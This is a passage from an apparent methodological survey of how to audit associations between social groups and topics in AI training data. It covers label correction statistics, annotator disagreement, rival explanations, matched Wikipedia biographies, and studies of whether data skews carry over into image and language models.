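The table, calculated from the formulas above, shows roughly how many human labels are needed to estimate a true rate of 5% to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence. It assumes a sensitivity of 80%, a practically unlimited supply of machine labels, and sampled texts that are independent of one another.

| Method | Group A (false positive rate 10%) | Group B (false positive rate 2%) |
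|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 1,800 | 1,800 |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | 7,300 | 1,700 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 3,800 | 1,100 |
| The same, with the machine labels given less weight | 1,500 | 900 |
| Design-based learning, with extra sampling of flagged texts | 900 | 600 |

For group A, two of the corrections need more human labels than counting the human labels alone, because the classifier makes so many errors that subtracting them adds more uncertainty than the machine labels remove. *PPI++* (2023), an improved version of prediction-powered inference, deals with this by giving the machine labels less weight when they are poor. The last row assumes the best possible split between flagged and unflagged texts, which an auditor would not know in advance.

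Two groups measured this precisely can still look somewhat different by chance. If both have a true rate of 5%, the interval for their ratio runs from about 0.75 to 1.33. Accepting a margin of two percentage points cuts all the numbers in the table by three quarters. But estimating a rate of 0.5% to within 0.1 percentage points takes about 19,000 human labels per group without a classifier. Texts from the same website tend to be alike, so the numbers of labels actually needed are higher.

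Labeling 1,800 pages for one group and one topic takes 30 hours at a minute per page. One set of labeled pages can serve several topics if readers mark all the topics at once.

Detecting that error rates differ between groups takes fewer labels than correcting for the difference. An auditor needs about 135 off-topic texts per group for an 80% chance of detecting a gap between false positive rates of 10% and 2%. Detecting a gap between 20% and 30% takes about 290, close to Crayton's estimate of 292. Crayton also reports a correction with too few labels (48 per group), which gave a difference of 3.2 points with an interval from −14.6 to +19.7. An auditor with a small budget can therefore first check whether the error rates differ, and withhold the comparison if they clearly do.

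### Choosing the model and the prompt

An auditor who uses a language model as the classifier must also choose a model and word the prompt, and those choices can change the conclusion. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) repeated 37 labelling tasks from published social science with 18 models and several prompts per task. For 2,361 comparisons between two sets of texts, they checked whether machine labels led to the same conclusion as human labels. One comparison tested whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones.

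The best models led to a wrong conclusion about 31% of the time and the smallest about 50%, when comparisons with and without a real difference are weighted equally. GPT-4o's labels produced a significant difference in 26% of the comparisons where human labels showed none. Where there was a real difference, GPT-4o's labels missed it 32% of the time and reversed it 4% of the time. Even when they got the direction right, the estimated size of the difference was off by 40% on average. Some highly accurate labels, with an F1 of 0.93, still led to wrong conclusions half the time.

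For 94% of the comparisons with no real difference, a researcher could find at least one combination of model and prompt that produced a significant one. For 68% of those with a real difference, at least one combination reversed it. Choosing from only the seven best models still allowed a false difference in 70% of cases. Baumann and colleagues recommend choosing the models and prompts in advance and reporting the results from all of them.

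The models behind these figures are old, and newer ones probably make fewer mistakes. Some "wrong" conclusions are also close calls, where human and machine labels gave results just on opposite sides of the significance threshold. The error rate was highest near that threshold. But the datasets had at most about 10,000 texts. In a much larger web crawl, almost any difference in error rates would be statistically significant, so false differences could be even more common.

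The study's results are less favourable to corrections than those in the papers that introduced them. Design-based learning and a related method reduced the rate of false differences to about the usual 5%, but missed up to 60 percentage points more of the real ones than an uncorrected mixture of human and machine labels did. Using 1,000 human labels and no machine labels gave the lowest overall risk, about 20%. This may be because poor machine labels add little information, so a valid confidence interval has to be wide (see the table above). TeBlunthuis and colleagues likewise advise researchers to start with human labels and use a classifier only if those can't answer the question.

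### Can several models replace human readers?

Several models can agree on a label and still be wrong. *Wisdom of the AI Crowd (AI-CROWD) for Ground Truth Approximation* tests the majority vote of eleven models against human labels. On 1,000 news articles, the models' agreement was high (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.90), but the majority label matched the human one only 87.4% of the time, compared with 91.3% for the best single model.

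The models were wrong on about 14% of the articles on average, and the majority was wrong on 12.6%. If their mistakes had been independent, the majority would have been wrong on well under 1%. So the models mostly made the same mistakes, or the human labels they were compared with were wrong. Adding more models of the same kind would not fix this. The researchers do not take agreement as proof that a label is valid.

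If models share mistakes that affect one group more than another, their agreement will make a false difference look well supported. Disagreement between models is more useful, because it shows which texts people should read first. The auditor must still have people read some texts on which the models agree, or the shared mistakes will go undetected.

### When human readers disagree

All these corrections assume that the human labels are correct, but people often disagree about sensitive topics. *AraCrypto-ML* (2026), a study of Arabic Facebook posts about cryptocurrency, applied the Rogan–Gladen correction with different sets of human labels. The uncorrected share of educational posts was 23.3%. The corrected share was 19.5% with the agreed labels, 12.7% with the first annotator's and 24.0% with the second's. Switching between annotators therefore changed the estimate by 11.3 percentage points,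 while correcting it with the agreed labels changed it by 3.8.

A strict reader distorts a comparison between two groups less than it distorts the rate for one group, provided the same reader labels both. If one person reads the texts about Muslims and another reads those about Christians, a difference between the readers will look like a difference between the groups. Each reader should therefore get a random mix of texts from every group.

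Baumann and colleagues dropped texts on which annotators disagreed. That made sense for testing models, but an audit that did the same could remove more texts about one group than about another and so change the comparison. It is better to keep the disputed texts and repeat the calculation with each annotator's labels. If A's rate is about twice B's with every annotator's labels, the disagreement doesn't affect the conclusion. If the ratio is 2 with one annotator's labels and 1 with another's, the auditor should report both and look at the disputed texts. Often the topic needs a clearer definition, for example one that settles whether a page about a hospital's finances counts as health.

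Readers can also share a bias, and then they will agree and still be wrong. A swap test can reveal this too, provided each reader sees only one version of a text.

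## When does a disproportionate association show bias?

Human checks of the labels may confirm that text about elderly people concerns illness more often than text about other people. This could be because writers think of the elderly as sick, or because hospitals and care homes publish a lot of web pages. The topic counts would look the same either way, so an auditor who wants to call the difference a bias needs evidence of where it came from and a reason to think it is wrong.

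### Rival explanations

| Explanation | Example | Evidence in its favour |
|---|---|---|
| Different circumstances | Older people are ill more often | Independent statistics show a similar difference |
| Mix of sources | Medical sites supply much of the text | The difference shrinks when the auditor compares similar sources |
| Selective reporting | Newspapers mention older people mainly when they are ill | One newspaper's coverage departs from an independent record of events |
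| The group's own advocacy or health information | A charity publishes guides to memory loss | Many of the texts come from the group's organisations or address its members |
| Hostile writing | Writers mock older people as senile | Readers find contempt or sweeping claims in a random sample |

Several explanations for a disproportionate association can be true at once, so it is useful to estimate how much each contributes. The auditor can start by reading a random sample of texts that involve both the group and the topic, noting who published each one, whom it addresses and what it claims about the group. With 200 texts, the margin of error for the share in any category is at most seven percentage points.

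Checking whether the text matches people's circumstances requires outside data, because a sample doesn't include events nobody wrote about. These data are hard to compare with text. If a tenth of a group has an illness, a tenth of the pages about the group should not necessarily mention it, since people write more about problems than about uneventful days. Comparing several conditions within one group works better. Suppose arthritis were five times as common as dementia among older people but had half as many pages. Prevalence alone could not explain the emphasis on dementia, though its severity might.

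### Dementia and discrimination

In the SoUnD demonstrations, "dementia" was among the words most associated with "elderly" in C4, and discrimination was among the top topics for "transgender" in LAION-400M's captions. Díaz and colleagues published no rates for either association, so we will assume for the sake of argument that both are disproportionate.

Dementia is mainly a disease of old age, which must explain some of its link with "elderly", although most older people don't have it. The mix of sources probably explains a good deal more, since the top topics for "elderly" point to clinical papers and care-home websites, and probably some health information for patients and their families. Díaz and colleagues note that "dementia" can convey negative sentiment, but using the word in a clinical abstract doesn't express a low opinion of the patients. To test for selective reporting, an auditor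 could count how many of one newspaper's articles about people over 70 are about illness, including articles that don't use the word "elderly".

Discrimination, unlike dementia, is something other people do to the group. Transgender people do face it, and surveys could show how often. Campaigning organisations have good reason to write about it, and captions on news photographs of protests and court cases would mention it. Hostile writing is a less likely source, because a page can insult transgender people without discussing discrimination. A developer who deleted all text labelled "discrimination" might therefore remove complaints about it but keep the hostile writing.

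Selective reporting could still matter. If captions identify people as transgender only when there is a conflict, a search for "transgender" will find captions about conflict and miss a transgender engineer whose caption mentions only a bridge.

### Why a topic label doesn't show the writer's stance

A classifier can correctly give the same topic label to a post that uses a slur and a news report that condemns the slur. The audit then counts both as evidence of the same association. Opposing a stereotype can therefore strengthen the measured link. If 1,000 pages claim that a group is prone to crime and campaigners publish 1,000 rebuttals, the number of pages that discuss the group in connection with crime doubles.

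Philosophers distinguish between using words and mentioning them. Someone who quotes a claim to reject it is mentioning its words. Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, tested whether software can make this distinction. They paired hateful or false statements with replies that challenged them. In one pair, the first writer asserts that Jews are born greedy, and the second explains that the charge comes from medieval stereotypes. Across 1,826 pairs, the longest run of words shared by a statement and its reply averaged 3.4 words.

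Google's Perspective flagged 21% of the replies to hateful statements as hate when the researchers used its score for attacks on identity. GPT-4 flagged 9%. Both figures have margins of error of several percentage points, and the models are now old. Across hate and misinformation, GPT-4 wrongly flagged 16% of the replies it had failed to recognise as mentions and 5% of those it had recognised. Both systems mistook some rebuttals for harmful statements even though they were supposed to detect such statements, and a topic classifier doesn't try to tell the two apart.

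### How often is a co-occurrence a generalisation?

A sentence can mention a group and include an unflattering word without connecting the two. For example, in a sentence about a Nigerian pop singer whose fiancé is "entirely untrustworthy", the adjective describes the fiancé.

The example comes from *GeniL*, in which Davani, Venkatesh and colleagues (2024) measured how often such pairs express a generalisation, meaning a suggestion that a characteristic applies to everyone in a group. They took pairs of identity terms and attributes from a multilingual version of the SeeGULL stereotype list, then collected over 50,000 sentences containing them, at most 15 per pair, from mC4, a multilingual web collection. Three people read each sentence, and the majority decided whether it generalised. If so, the readers also judged whether it promoted the generalisation ("as French they must be rude") or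 only mentioned it ("people think the French are very rude").

Only 5.9% of the sentences generalised. The rate ranged from 1.9% in Hindi to 8.7% in Bengali, and was 7.7% in English. It was only slightly higher for pairs that people in the relevant country recognised as stereotypes (6.5%) than for other pairs (4.8%). In English, 79% of the generalising sentences promoted the generalisation, compared with 45% in Arabic.

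The rate also varied widely between identity terms, so an auditor can't divide every count by 17. Two groups could appear equally often with negative attributes even if writers stereotyped one far more.

The 5.9% figure doesn't apply directly to topic audits, because it describes pairs of words in single sentences, whereas a topic label usually covers a whole page. A page on crime might contain one generalisation among a hundred neutral sentences. The limit of 15 sentences also gives rare pairs more weight than they have in mC4 as a whole. And the study missed stereotypes that writers imply or spread over two sentences, as in "I met a French man at the train station. Of course, he was rude!"

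Davani and colleagues also trained software to find generalisations. It scored 58.7 out of 100 overall on a measure that combines the share of its detections that are right with the share of generalisations it finds. Random guessing would score about 6. The best models scored about 70 in English but only 18 in Bengali. An auditor of English text could use such software to choose sentences for people to read, but shouldn't rely on its counts alone.

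### Matching similar biographies on Wikipedia

Matching can address several rival explanations at once, while splitting a collection by source addresses only one. In *Controlled Analyses of Social Biases in Wikipedia Bios*, Field, Park and colleagues (2021) compared each biography of a woman or a member of a minority group with one of a similar person outside that group. An American actress, for example, might be paired with an American actor.

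They started with 444,045 English articles about living people, collected in March 2020. To find similar people, they used the categories that Wikipedia editors add to articles, such as "Directors of Apple Inc." Sharing a rare category counted for more than sharing a common one. Simply counting shared categories would favour articles with many categories, while dividing by an article's number of categories would favour articles with few. The researchers therefore divided by a compromise figure:

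0.7 × 9.3 + 0.3 × the article's number of categories,

where 9.3 is the average number. An article with 30 categories is divided by 15.5 instead of 30. They discarded pairs that had fewer than two categories in common.

This method gave the best matches overall in tests on random sets of articles, where no bias should appear. For the racial groups, the comparison articles were about Americans whom editors had not marked as belonging to a racial minority. The researchers estimated that 90% of them were white.

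Before matching, the words most typical of men's biographies included "season", "League" and "club". Matching replaced these with words such as "himself" and "wife", and removed "actress" from the women's list. The sports words had mostly reflected how many male athletes have articles rather than how editors write about men.

It also changed the comparison of average article lengths, in words:

| Group | Before matching: group | Before matching: others | After matching: group | After matching: others |
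|---|---|---|---|---|
| African American | 902 | 711 | 943 | 959 |
| Asian American | 738 | 711 | 792 | 854 |
| Hispanic or Latino American | 973 | 711 | 1,017 | 1,027 |

Before matching, Wikipedia articles about African American, Hispanic and Asian American people were significantly longer than articles about other Americans. After matching, the differences for African American and Hispanic people were no longer significant, and the difference for Asian Americans had reversed. An auditor who used only the unmatched figures would have concluded that Wikipedia covers Asian Americans in slightly more detail than other Americans, when it covers them in less detail than similar people.

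Several differences remained after matching. Articles about cisgender women averaged 669 words, compared with 792 for articles about similar men. They were also newer, had fewer edits and were available in fewer languages. Articles about African Americans and Asian Americans were also available in fewer languages than those about similar people.

Of the remaining differences, the one closest to a topic association concerns gender identity. "Personal Life" sections made up 7.3% of articles about transgender women, compared with 1.9% for similar cisgender men. For non-binary people, the figures were 8.5% and 2.7%. These sections often focused on the person's gender identity. The samples were small (134 and 127 pairs), but occupation is unlikely to explain differences this large. Editors may be treating gender identity as remarkable only in some people. They may also be recording a transition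 that the person has discussed publicly, which has no equivalent in most other biographies.

Field and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot always separate editors' bias from inequality in society. Comparing languages sometimes helps. Among 912 matched pairs available in both English and Spanish, the Spanish articles about African Americans averaged 660 words, against 824 for similar people. The English articles about the same African Americans were no shorter than their matches. Because the people are the same in both languages, the gap in Spanish can't be due to their having done less worth writing about. Spanish-speaking editors or the sources available to them are more likely causes.

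Matching dropped about 40% of the articles about women, so the results describe only women with a reasonably close male counterpart. It also deliberately removes differences in occupation, even though readers of the whole encyclopaedia still encounter far more male footballers than female ones.

### What distribution would be right?

Some researchers hold that a skewed picture can harm a group even when every text is accurate. Someone who reads about older people only as patients may stop expecting them to be anything else. *StereoDetect* (2025) cites Blum's work on how stereotyping hides people's individuality and the diversity within a group, and creates moral distance from them. Even a flattering stereotype can lead others to treat people in ways that make them behave as expected. In *Beyond Behaviorist Representational Harms*, Chien and Danks (2024) describe the harm as changes in what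 people think and feel, such as considering fewer careers or becoming more anxious. They suggest measuring it with established psychological questionnaires.

These harms come from people's beliefs, however, and a topic table doesn't show what anyone believes. Chien and Danks themselves criticise the assumption that people who see negative associations will accept them as true, since people also reason and have their own experiences. Removing accurate text also has a downside. Fewer pages about dementia would make the picture of old age less medical, but families dealing with the disease would have less help.

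An opposing view is that text should reflect the world, and that equal topic rates would misrepresent it. To make dementia as common in text about children as in text about older people, a developer would have to delete nearly all pages on dementia in old age or invent cases among children. Davani, Dev and colleagues (2025) similarly say in *A Comprehensive Framework to Operationalize Social Stereotypes for Responsible AI Evaluations* that describing French kings of the 1600s as white is factual, not stereotypical. Chien and Danks argue that depicting less-educated people as less creditworthy may be permissible if that describes the current economy. The information could help people design fairer policy, while a lending system that ignored it might approve loans to people who lack the support they need.

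Applying this view requires a way to decide what "the world" looks like, and official records can be skewed too. COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate whether defendants will reoffend, counts a new arrest as a new crime, so it includes false arrests and misses crimes that don't lead to an arrest. A collection whose crime stories matched arrest records would have the same faults.

An association can be accurate and still cause harm. *StereoTales* (2026), a study of stereotypes in language models, asks survey participants whether an association reinforces a harmful stereotype and, separately, whether it is common in real-world data. The instructions state that both answers can be yes.

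In *Language (Technology) is Power*, Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020) object to calling something "bias" without saying how it is harmful, to whom and why. They reviewed 146 papers on bias in language software. About a third gave no apparent ethical reason for concern, and 16% had a vague motivation or none. Papers described quite different things as racial bias, including unpleasant associations with African Americans' names and higher toxicity scores for African American English. Although 21% of the papers cited unfair allocation of things such as jobs or credit as a motivation, only four in total proposed a way to measure or reduce it.

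The review covered software, but the same demand makes sense for an audit of topics in text collections. "Elderly people are disproportionately associated with health" leaves all four points open. A fuller claim might be that local newspapers rarely mention people over 70 unless they are ill, which could lead employers to underestimate older applicants. Researchers could check both parts of that claim. Blodgett and colleagues also regard demeaning a group, or failing to recognise that it exists, as harmful in itself, even if no one loses a job as a result.

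This standard can be hard to apply because auditors often don't know what a dataset's users will do with it. Some skews may be bad enough to correct anyway. Díaz and colleagues give the example of overwhelmingly sexual words and images associated with "Asian". That case arguably meets the standard already, since it is easy to say whom the skew demeans and how. In less obvious cases, an auditor can publish an association for further study without calling it a bias.

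Papers often don't state which standard they use. For gendered words in C4, Díaz and colleagues suggest drawing more text from sources with more equal topic distributions, which treats equality as the goal. Few people would propose making dementia equally common as a topic in text about different age groups. This difference seems reasonable, because age affects the risk of dementia far more than gender affects whether someone belongs in an article about history. But topic counts alone can't justify that judgement, which also depends on facts about the world and views about fairness.

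### Does a topic count measure bias?

Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, distinguish a concept from the quantity that researchers use to measure it. One of their examples is software that American healthcare providers used to choose patients for extra care. The software measured patients' needs by the cost of their care. Black patients often had less access to care, so their care cost less than that of equally ill white patients. In one such system, only 18% of the patients selected were Black. Accurate cost figures could still be a poor measure of need.

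A topic's lift can likewise be correct and still be a poor measure of bias. Jacobs and Wallach describe seven aspects of validity, which translate into questions for a topic audit:

| Aspect of validity | Question for the auditor |
|---|---|
| Face | Do the flagged pairings look plausible to people who know the group? |
| Content | Does the measure cover everything that "bias" means here, including stance? |
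| Convergent | Does it agree with other good measures, such as people's ratings of the same text? |
| Discriminant | Does it mostly track something else, such as the number of medical sites? |
| Predictive | Does it predict anything outside the audit, such as readers' beliefs? |
| Hypothesis | Does it support what researchers already know about stereotypes? |
| Consequential | What happens to people if a developer acts on the result? |

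A topic count covers the concept of bias poorly because it leaves out the writer's stance, the person's role in the story and any generalisation about the group. It is a much better measure of which subjects occur with which groups, so the simplest remedy is often to call the result an association between topics and groups instead of bias.

People's judgements about whether a pairing is stereotypical need checking too. In the 2024 study *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, a language model compared pairs of chatbot answers meant for two different groups. When the researchers told the model which group had received which answer, it labelled nearly any difference a harmful stereotype. They reduced the problem by hiding this information and asking the model which answer would stereotypically go to which group. Human reviewers could make the same mistake, so auditors could remove the group names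 from two lists of topics and ask reviewers which list belongs to which group. If reviewers can't tell, the difference probably doesn't match a familiar stereotype, though it could still be harmful.

Better measurement won't resolve a disagreement that comes from different ideas of fairness. Jacobs and Wallach describe one such dispute over COMPAS, a tool that rates defendants' risk of reoffending. Critics showed that it wrongly rated Black defendants as high-risk more often than white ones. The developer replied that a high-risk rating meant the same probability of reoffending for both groups. Other researchers then proved that a system like COMPAS can't meet both standards when the groups' reoffending rates differ. A topic audit can face the same conflict, because when two groups' circumstances differ, their text can't reflect those circumstances and also have equal topic rates.

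### Equal topic shares can hide bias

Suppose crime is the topic of 10% of the texts about each of two groups. Members of group A are suspects in 60% of those crime texts, while members of group B are suspects in 20% and otherwise appear as victims, lawyers or police officers. Group A's members are therefore suspects in 6% of all the texts about them and group B's in 2%, but the topic table lists crime at 10% for both groups. The same problem arises with the model-written school stories about Maria and Sarah.

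Opposite skews in different sources can also cancel out. Suppose half of each group's text comes from forums and half from newspapers. Crime accounts for 20% of the forum text about group A and 5% of the newspaper text. For group B, the figures are 10% and 15%. Each group's overall share is 12.5%, even though crime's share is twice as high for A in the forums and three times as high for B in the newspapers.

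A group can also have an ordinary mix of topics but hardly any text. Topic shares don't reveal this kind of neglect, but the number of documents does.

Equal shares can even mean that writers are ignoring a problem. If transgender people faced discrimination far more often than others, but text about them mentioned it no more often, the topic table would look balanced because writers had left out much of the discrimination.

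## Do associations in training data carry over into models?

Most auditors examine training data to learn how a model will behave. A table that links "elderly" with illness helps only if the model learns that link and keeps it through the later training that turns it into a product. Díaz and colleagues do not tie any distribution of topics to a fixed risk, and they say the effects of changing the data are often an open question, partly because training a large model costs too much for researchers to try many versions. They advise treating a skew in the data as a reason to test the model for the same skew.

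Most of the evidence comes from comparing existing models with their training data. A few experiments change the data and retrain the model.

### Gender in LAION-400M and in image models

Girrbach and colleagues used their labels for the people in LAION-400M to check whether gender imbalances in the images matched those in models. They took words for kinds of people, such as "sailor" and "homeowner", from two published lists and kept those that appeared at least 100 times in the captions. That left 2,261 words from one list and 356 from the other.

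Each word's bias score in the data came from images that had the word in their captions and showed only women or only men. The score was the share of these images that showed women.

The researchers measured bias in CLIP models trained on LAION-400M and in Stable Diffusion, which generates images from written prompts. For the CLIP models, they calculated each word's average similarity to a set of pictures of women, subtracted its average similarity to pictures of men, and divided the result by the standard deviation. For Stable Diffusion, they used prompts such as "A picture of a sailor". They kept images that showed one person whom another model could label as male or female, stopping at 100 usable images or 500 attempts per word. The model's score for each word was the share of women in these images.

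Finally, they plotted the data score against the model score, with one point per word, and fitted a straight line. On the longer list, R² for a CLIP model was 0.57, 0.64 or 0.71, depending on which pictures of women and men they used. It was highest with pictures from LAION-400M itself. For two versions of Stable Diffusion it was 0.64 and 0.63. Correlations were weaker on the shorter list, which includes more general words such as adjectives.

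R² is the share of the variation between words that the line accounts for. An R² of 0.64 means that the gender balance of a word's training images is a good but imperfect guide to how female the model's version will be, relative to other words. It does not mean that balancing the images would remove 64% of the model's bias.

A high R² does not mean that the model and the data are equally skewed. Suppose women appear in 20%, 40% and 60% of the training images for three occupations, and in 10%, 20% and 30% of the images a model generates. A straight line fits these points perfectly, so R² is 1, even though the model halves women's share for each occupation.

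The result is also a correlation, because Girrbach and colleagues didn't train a model on altered data. A model trained on some other web collection might match LAION-400M's figures nearly as well, since most nurses are women in both collections. Some of the match could come from labelling errors. One of the models that helped label the training images also labelled the generated ones, so if it tended to label anyone in a nurse's uniform as a woman, the error would appear in both sets of images. That effect is probably small, since the gender labels were fairly accurate.

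Fitting a curve instead of a straight line raised R² by only one to three points. The researchers suspect that some of the remaining variation comes from indirect links, where a word picks up an association from other words that often appear with it. A table of direct co-occurrences would not capture these links.

The same test for race and ethnicity was inconclusive because too few of the words appeared with people who weren't perceived as white. It therefore does not show whether the models learned the association in the captions between people perceived as Middle Eastern and words about crime.

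### When a model looks more skewed than its data

In *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023) asked whether Stable Diffusion exaggerates the gender imbalances in its training images. They compared 62 occupations, using short prompts such as "A photo of the face of an engineer". Their measure is how much further from an even split the generated images are:

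amplification = |% women in generated images − 50| − |% women in training images − 50|

For engineers, 25% of the training images showed women, but only 10% of the generated images did, an amplification of 15 percentage points.

But more than half the captions stated the person's gender, while the prompts never did. Caption writers mentioned gender more often when it was unexpected. They did so for 68% of the female mechanics but only 30% of the male ones. Of the engineer images whose captions didn't mention gender, 10% showed women, the same share as in the generated images.

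The table shows the average amplification across occupations as the researchers made the two sets of text more alike:

| Training captions | Prompts | Amplification (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| All that name the occupation | Short prompts | 12.57 |
| Those that don't state gender | Short prompts | 8.66 |
| Those most similar to the prompts | Short prompts | 6.76 |
| Most similar, and don't state gender | Short prompts | 4.35 |
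| All that name the occupation | The captions themselves | 0.68 |
| Those that don't state gender | The captions themselves | 2.05 |

The 0.68 figure makes the model look better than it is, because many of the captions specified a gender. The 2.05 figure better reflects how the model behaves when no gender is specified. The averages also exclude occupations that leaned towards one gender in the training images and the other in the generated ones.

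People rarely write image generator prompts that look like captions, so they may still see a higher share of men among engineers than the full training set contains. The study shows only that much of this gap comes from which training images the prompt resembles, and less from the model exaggerating what it learned. Wording mattered a lot, since "A portrait photo of an attorney" produced mostly men and "A photo of an attorney at work" produced mostly women.

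In an audit based on identity terms, captions that say "female engineer" are the easiest to find, but a model prompted with "an engineer" seems to draw mainly on captions that don't mention gender. To predict the model's behaviour, an auditor needs to look at those captions too, perhaps by labelling their images.

Neither study could trace all of Stable Diffusion's bias to LAION. The model processes prompts with a component taken from CLIP, and Seshadri and colleagues point out that CLIP's training data isn't public.

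### Diseases in The Pile

In *Cross-Care*, Chen, Gallifant and colleagues (2024) made a similar comparison for text, on a subject close to the health topics in the C4 audit. They counted how often the names of 89 diseases appeared within 250 tokens of words for six racial or ethnic groups and three gender groups in The Pile, an 825-gigabyte collection of English text.

They then gave language models sentences built from ten templates, such as "[Disease] patients are usually [group] in America", and recorded the probability the models assigned to each version. For every disease, they ranked the groups by this probability and compared the ranking with the one in The Pile and, for 15 diseases, with official American figures. Kendall's tau measures the agreement between two rankings, where 1 means the same order, −1 the reverse order and 0 no relationship.

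For the Pythia and Mamba models, which were trained only on The Pile, agreement with the official figures was close to zero. Agreement with The Pile was usually higher, especially for gender. Other models of the time, including Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen1.5, were no closer to the official figures, with scores from −0.73 to 0.33 and a median of −0.05.

The models reflected their training text somewhat better than they reflected the world, but not closely. In The Pile, men were the top gender group for 59 of the 89 diseases, and the larger models followed the text's gender pattern less closely than the smaller ones did. For race, the models and The Pile often disagreed about the top group. The models ranked Hispanic people second from last for nearly every disease, while in The Pile Indigenous people were second from last for 86 of the 89. Chen and colleagues write in their introduction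 that the models' rankings align with the training data whatever the model's size, but these detailed results are more mixed.

Some of the mismatch comes from the comparison itself. The official figures are rates within each group, while the template is about which group makes up most of the patients. In a country with a white majority, most people with a disease can be white even if another group has a higher rate, so a model could complete the template correctly and still not match the official ranking. The counts from The Pile have the same problem. White people came first for 87 of the 89 diseases, probably because "white" appears so often overall, including in phrases such as "white blood cells", which the researchers had no practical way to exclude. Lift would have been a fairer measure than raw counts.

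The gender comparison mostly avoids this problem because there are about as many women as men. It also showed no correlation with the official figures, although a test with 15 diseases and two groups is coarse.

The language of the templates also affected the results. Llama and Mistral models leaned towards women in Chinese and towards men in French. An audit of the English part of a collection may therefore not reliably show how a model answers in another language.

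### Changing the text and training again

Retraining a model on altered data gives better evidence of cause. In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) used OLMo 2, a language model whose developers have published its training data and many checkpoints (copies saved during training). They went back to an early checkpoint, altered the next batch of documents, and repeated that stretch of training.

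To study gender bias, the researchers used sentences such as "The developer argued with the designer because she did not like the design" and asked the model whom the pronoun referred to. A biased model is more accurate when the pronoun fits the stereotype. They picked professions for which the model showed this bias, found the documents that mentioned them, and changed the stereotypical pronouns to the opposite gender. After retraining, the accuracy gap was smaller in both model sizes tested, for both male-stereotyped and female-stereotyped professions.

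The researchers changed every matching pronoun in these documents, whether or not it referred to the person in that profession. Co-occurrence within a document, which simple topic audits also count, was therefore enough to identify text that affected the model. But the researchers trained the models on altered text for only a short time (500 steps for the smaller model and 150 for the larger) and tested them immediately afterwards, so the effect might fade with further training on ordinary text.

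In a companion experiment on facts, co-occurrence only partly explained what the model learned. The researchers removed documents that mentioned both halves of a fact, such as "Paris" and "France", just before the model would have learned it. Accuracy fell but stayed 31 to 67 percentage points above the score for guessing the most common answer. Learning stopped only when they replaced every document that mentioned either half, which was 17% to 44% of the batch. When only the documents with both halves were removed, the model may have learned the facts from earlier batches or by connecting documents that each contained one half. If social associations work the same way, deleting the pages that link a group with a topic won't always remove the link from the model.

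*Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) describes training small language models from scratch. The researchers added a gender-reversed copy of every sentence with a gendered term, which made the training text about 59% larger and clearly limited the growth of bias during training. As a control, they duplicated the same number of randomly chosen sentences. This reduced bias only slightly, so the balance between genders mattered more than the extra text. Repeating the training with different random starting points gave similar results.

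Broader changes to the data have had less predictable effects. Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, compared 25 models that differed only in their training data. They used two tests that pair sentences, such as one calling Italians lazy and one calling them diligent, and measure how often a model prefers the stereotype. A score of 50% means no preference. Leaving out Reddit moved the gender scores closer to 50% on both tests but moved the race scores in opposite directions. Blending two collections of training data could also give a worse result than using either alone. Models trained on each alone scored 61.0% and 61.9%, while a model trained on a quarter of the first and three quarters of the second scored 63.5%.

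Chance accounts for some of the differences in bias scores between models. Across ten models trained on the same data with different random seeds, the overall score on one test varied by 3.9 percentage points, but the score for stereotypes about physical appearance varied by 19.4 points. A single retrained model is therefore weak evidence about any one type of bias.

Training on medical text can also have unpredictable effects. *Building Trust in Clinical LLMs* (2025) uses questions about prescribing opioids to compare models trained on a healthcare collection with models trained on general web text. The two sets of models overprescribed and underprescribed for different groups. For instance, the healthcare models underprescribed for elderly patients. A developer could not have predicted this from a table showing that "elderly" is associated with health topics, because the table doesn't show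 whether the text recommends more treatment or less.

### What later training changes

Developers first train a language model to predict text from a huge collection (pre-training) and then train it further to follow instructions and give answers people prefer (post-training). An audit of the pre-training text would matter much less if post-training erased the associations the model learned from it.

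Yahia and colleagues followed models through both stages, testing more than 780 checkpoints. For the smallest OLMo 2 model, most of the rise in stereotyped preferences came in the first 7% of pre-training, while the model was also learning basic language skills. The researchers also calculated PMI in samples of the training text. For the pair of sentences about Italy, they compared how strongly "Italy" is associated with "lazy" and with "diligent". The models tended to prefer a stereotype more strongly when the text contained a stronger association with the stereotyped word relative to the alternative, even after adjusting for word frequency and sentence length. This correlation appeared early and largely survived post-training. It is the closest evidence so far that the kind of association an audit measures persists in a language model, although it concerns pairs of words and not topic labels.

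The researchers tested whether post-training changed how the models produce these preferences. They scrambled the word that names the group, which weakened the preference, and then restored the model's internal signals one location at a time. The locations that brought the preference back were much the same before and after post-training. Signals copied from the pre-trained model into the post-trained one restored the preference about as well as the post-trained model's own signals.

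The strength of the preferences did change a little, but in no consistent direction. For stereotypes about professions, it rose by 14% in OLMo 2 and 10% in Qwen2.5 but fell by 9% in Llama 3.2. These three models are very small, and the tests measure which sentence a model assigns a higher probability to, not what it tells a user. A chatbot can learn to avoid calling Italians lazy and still assign a higher probability to "Italians are lazy" than to its opposite.

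Two older studies found broadly similar results. *Aligning to What?* (2025) examines covert bias, such as the traits and occupations a model associates with African American English. Further training on human preferences did not significantly change most of Mistral's scores, and Llama 3's seemed only slightly easier to shift. In Cross-Care, some post-training methods left Llama 2's ranking of racial groups almost unchanged. The ranking changed more in the chat version, which learned from human feedback, and in a version with extra medical training, but neither version's ranking moved closer to the official disease figures.

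Yahia and colleagues conclude that developers need to act during pre-training to reduce bias effectively, but their comparison of 25 collections suggests that swapping or filtering whole sources is unreliable. The changes that worked in the retraining experiments were much more specific, such as reversing the pronouns around particular professions. No one seems to have tried an equivalent for topics, such as adding pages about older people at work and then checking what the model associates with age.

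## What happens to text about a group once it is labelled sensitive?

Developers usually filter training data before anyone audits it, deleting pages that a word list or classifier marks as obscene, toxic or low-quality. Advertising systems use similar labels to keep advertisements away from some subjects, and chatbots use them to decline some requests.

### The word list behind C4

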